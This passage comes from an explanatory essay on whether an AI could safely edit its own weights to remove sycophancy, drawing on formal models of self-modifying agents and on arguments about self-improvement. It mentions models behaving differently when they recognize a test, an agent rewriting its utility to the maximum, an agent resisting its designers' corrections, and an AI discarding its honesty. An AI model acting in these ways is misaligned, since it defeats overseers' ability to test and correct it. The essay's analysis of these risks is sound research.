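The limit is looser when the model has many behaviors to check. If it tested each of 100 neighboring behaviors 490 times and saw no failures, it could be 95% confident only that every failure rate was below about 1.5%.

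An AI could generate and grade millions of test conversations, so the number of trials may not be the main obstacle. But the rule assumes the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will be used in. No number of ordinary questions would have revealed the conditional misalignment Dubiński and colleagues found. More trials also don't help if the grader misses a certain kind of failure, or if the copy behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

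The rule also covers only clear failures. To detect a shift in judgment, such as the optimism about the stock market in models whose refusal has been removed, the AI has to think of asking that kind of question and then compare the average answers of the original and the edited copy.

### Is there a cheaper route?

Instead of editing its weights, an AI could train a new network, which is expensive, or block the behavior as it occurs, which leaves the disposition in the weights. Blocking may be good enough for a mild fault.

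### What formal models leave out

Most theoretical work on self-modifying agents assumes that an agent can change itself exactly as it likes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), for example, models an agent that, with each action, both does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use next. A utility function scores each course of events by how good it is. The agent can pick any function from a given set, and the new function takes effect at once.

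Their example is an agent that plays chess for reward and discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens. The result depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent uses whatever utility function it will have later. It runs the command, because every outcome will then count as perfect.
- An **ignorant** agent overlooks the effect of self-modification on its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
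- A **realistic** agent predicts its later actions and judges them by its present utility function. It leaves the command alone, because it would play worse chess afterwards.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

Q = E[u + γ V(π′)]

Here u is the immediate utility, π′ is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will follow after the change, V is the value of that policy by the agent's current standards, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original standards.

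They acknowledge that they overestimate the agent's ability to modify itself. They justify this by arguing that if an agent able to make any change would refrain from harmful ones, a less capable agent should have even fewer opportunities to make them. This is sensible for studying whether an agent would deliberately change its goals. But our question is whether an AI that wants one change can make only that change, and they assume that it can.

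The proof also assumes that the policy is optimal and that the agent knows what its modifications will do. The AI here has an unwanted disposition, so its policy isn't optimal, and it can't predict all the effects of an edit. To represent this, π′ would have to be uncertain. The AI would choose an edit and get one of many possible policies, some of them worse than the one it intended.

### Comparing the gain with the side effects

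Once the result of an edit is uncertain, the AI can compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Let α be the strength of the edit, from 0 for no change to 1 for full removal. The expected value of the edit is

value(α) = B(α) − K(α) − p(α) · H

B is the benefit of having less of the disposition, K is the damage the AI already knows about, p is the chance of serious harm that its tests missed, and H is the severity of that harm. Keeping the disposition has a value of 0.

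The numbers in this table are invented. Full removal counts as a gain of 100, and a serious hidden harm counts as a loss of 1,000. The last column assumes that the AI keeps its old weights, watches the edited copy in use, and catches 90% of hidden harms early. Each harm caught early counts as a loss of 50, so the average loss from a hidden harm falls from 1,000 to 145.

| Strength of edit | Benefit | Known damage | Chance of hidden harm | Value without rollback | Value with rollback |
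|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 40 | 5 | 1% | 25 | 34 |
| 50% | 70 | 15 | 2% | 35 | 52 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 8% | −30 | 38 |

If the AI could only keep the disposition or remove it completely, and couldn't undo the edit, it should keep the disposition. If it could also remove part of the disposition, removing half would be best. If it could undo the edit, even complete removal would be better than doing nothing, but removing half would still be best.

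The answer depends heavily on how bad hidden harm would be, which the AI knows least about. If hidden harm counted as a loss of 4,000 and the AI couldn't undo an edit, all three edits would have a negative value and the AI should leave the disposition alone.

Weakening an edit also doesn't always reduce the damage proportionally. With the projection edit from the first section, removing half of a direction reduces a neighboring feature's squared length by three quarters as much as removing all of it. The effect on behavior may differ, so an AI would have to measure both the benefit and the damage at several edit strengths.

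The AI could vary more than the strength of the edit. It could edit fewer layers, leave alone the weights that matter most for good corrections, or combine a weak edit with a reminder in the prompt. Each would give it more options than just keeping or removing the disposition.

Copies and rollback have limits too. Restoring the old weights doesn't reverse bad advice that users have already followed. A person or program must also detect the harm and restore the weights, and an edited model might rate its own changes as good. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the copy doing the reasoning kept its original weights, so the edited model didn't judge itself. But if the original is sycophantic, it may misclassify flattery as politeness when it grades the edited copy.

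### What happens over many edits?

An AI that removed one disposition might go on to edit others, and small errors could add up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended Everitt and colleagues' model to imperfect agents. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, the value it may have lost after t steps of possible self-modification is, in the worst case,

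min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the most the agent can lose is 100. The limit on its loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, and it reaches 100 after about 920. The limit grows because of discounting. An agent that gives little weight to the distant future can accept a change whose harm arrives late, because the harm looks negligible in advance even though it will be no smaller when it arrives.

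Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a utility function slightly different from the one people intended can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the same values of ε and γ, this limit is 2. It doesn't grow over time, because the agent has no reason to adopt changes that look bad by its own standards.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every agent to do so badly. They leave out humans' ability to correct the agent and assume it can make any modification it chooses. An imprecise edit resembles an imperfect choice, since both leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have had. If the comparison holds, editing errors could accumulate in the same way.

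*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another delayed harm. Self-edits that improve an agent's performance now can make it worse at learning later. This is especially likely if the edits let the agent grow more complex without limit, because a finite number of corrections may then no longer generalize. Our model's edit would avoid that growth, since changing existing weights doesn't enlarge the network. But if the edit made the model ignore valid corrections, its later mistakes would still be harder to fix in conversation.

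### Goals that regrow

Damage doesn't have to accumulate if something repairs it between edits. Goertzel (2026), in *Goals That Grow Back*, distinguishes three ways a system can have a goal. A goal is *stored* if a sentence stating it exists somewhere, such as in a prompt. It is *stable* if the system avoids deliberate changes that would lead away from it. It is *possessed* if the system's own processes rebuild both the goal and its influence on behavior after someone deletes it.

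Goertzel's test is to delete the sentence that states a goal and see what happens. If a person lost the part of the brain that held the goal of honesty, they would probably rebuild that goal from memories, habits and relationships. Most current AI systems would stop pursuing a goal if someone deleted it from their prompt.

Sycophancy in a language model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It isn't stored as a sentence that could simply be deleted. But an ordinary model's weights don't change between conversations, so once the habit was completely removed, it wouldn't return unless someone trained the model again. Goertzel's systems differ because they have a long-term memory that keeps influencing what they do.

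Goertzel proposes protecting values in such systems with a "gate" that checks deliberate changes and a "weave" of memories and connections from which a value can regrow. Neither is enough alone, because the gate can't stop slow damage from forgetting or tampering, and the weave can't survive one approved change that is too large. Together they can keep drift within limits if repair outpaces damage.

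A simple version of this condition shows why. Suppose each edit moves the system at most d away from its goal, and the repair before the next edit leaves a fraction r of the existing distance. The distance then never exceeds

d / (1 − r)

If each edit moves the system by 0.1 and repair then halves its total distance from the starting point, that distance stays below 0.2 after any number of edits. Without repair, ten edits could move the system by 1. The AI could therefore make larger edits if it allowed more time for repair between them.

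Goertzel also proposes measuring how firmly a system holds a goal by damaging a copy of the system in controlled ways and recording how quickly the goal recovers. An AI could run the same test on a disposition it wanted to lose, and fast recovery would indicate that one edit would not be enough. As of July 2026, Goertzel had worked out the theory but not yet run the experiments.

### Would an AI want to take the risk?

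Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI considering an improved version of itself faces the same alignment problem as people do. The new version might pursue different goals and be powerful enough to get its way.

Giving a successor the same objective may not preserve an AI's goals, because the goals it learned in training may differ from that objective. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal. It builds a better AI with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the developers' standard but a failure by the first AI's, since it doesn't value bending metal. The first AI can easily copy the reward function, but its learned goals are spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret.

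Salib concludes that what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning the improved version. Salib expects recognizing the risk to be the easiest and alignment the hardest. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would wait to improve itself until it had solved alignment. If it could align an improved version before it could create one, it would have no reason to wait.

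This is mainly an argument about building a more capable system. An edit against sycophancy is much less risky, since the edited copy keeps nearly all the original's weights and is no more powerful. But it raises a smaller version of the same problem, because a model that can't tell which weights hold its goals can't be sure that an edit leaves them unchanged. Fan and colleagues' model edited itself because the researchers had set it that task, so the experiment is little evidence of what an AI would choose.

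In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two ways later AIs might become able to reshape themselves, which current AIs can't do. An AI might learn to edit its own weights, or it might design a more comprehensible successor, which would avoid the entanglement altogether. Their account is compatible with Salib's view if the AI waits until it has learned enough. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Salib more about how long the wait would be and how much safety it would provide.

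Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that an AI will fix what it regards as flaws, and that people may not agree that they are flaws. An AI with something like human curiosity might replace that curiosity with a calculation of how useful each piece of information would be. In the comparison above, the AI decides what counts as a benefit and what counts as damage. If it doesn't value warmth, it wouldn't count losing warmth along with sycophancy as damage.

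They also doubt that an AI's statements about how it would like to change reveal much. When they asked ChatGPT in 2025, it gave a fluent answer about understanding context better, but language models will also say that they are hungry. A sycophantic model's answer is even less reliable, because it might say it wants to be less sycophantic just to please the user.

### Would an AI edit itself better than people edit it?

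A future AI might do better than the human editors behind most of this evidence. It could work faster, test many copies at once and find techniques that people haven't. If its developers allowed it, it would also have access to its own weights, while outside researchers lack access to the weights of most leading models.

An AI editing its own weights gains only a limited advantage from being the network it edits. If it reads its weights, it receives them as data, just as a person would. It also cannot rely on its written reasoning to explain its behavior, because some of its processing never appears there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

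A self-editing AI also has a disadvantage that greater skill doesn't remove, because each edit may alter the standards it uses to judge the next one. A human researcher may misjudge an edit but isn't changed by it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a revised system might relax its own criteria for accepting changes, so any earlier guarantee needs checking again. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues more abstractly that some part of a system has to stay fixed for the result to count as a modification of the same system, and that far-reaching self-modification can change even the parts that evaluate and represent the system.

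An AI can reduce this problem by having an unedited copy of itself evaluate the edits, testing on questions with known answers, and letting people or other models check the results. These safeguards make self-editing more like editing by people. An AI that used them would probably cause smaller side effects than today's researchers do, since it could add its skill to theirs, but it could do worse than them if it relied only on its own edited judgment.

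### The barrier protects good dispositions too

Whatever makes sycophancy hard to remove could also make honesty hard to remove, which would matter if an AI decided that its honesty was a flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI reflecting on its goals might discard any humane ones in an afternoon. If those goals were entangled with abilities the AI needed, even an AI that no longer cared about the goals would damage those abilities by editing the goals out directly.

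Whether entanglement protects a good disposition depends on what else shares its structure. An AI that wanted to stop being honest would object to becoming worse at mathematics, which is useful for almost any purpose, but it might not object to also becoming less fair. Entanglement between two good dispositions could therefore make things worse, since removing one might weaken both.

Some good dispositions are already easy to remove. For example, people have removed refusal from many open models. The results on harmful answers suggest that contrasting good and bad behavior in training makes a disposition easier to separate, which may also make good dispositions easier to remove. An AI willing to train a new network could also leave out its honesty in the same way as its sycophancy.

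A strong barrier would also make it harder for people to correct an AI. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic agent, which reliably protects its goals, would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong ones. Entanglement doesn't make an AI resist, but the designers' edit would cause the same wider damage whether or not the AI wanted their help.
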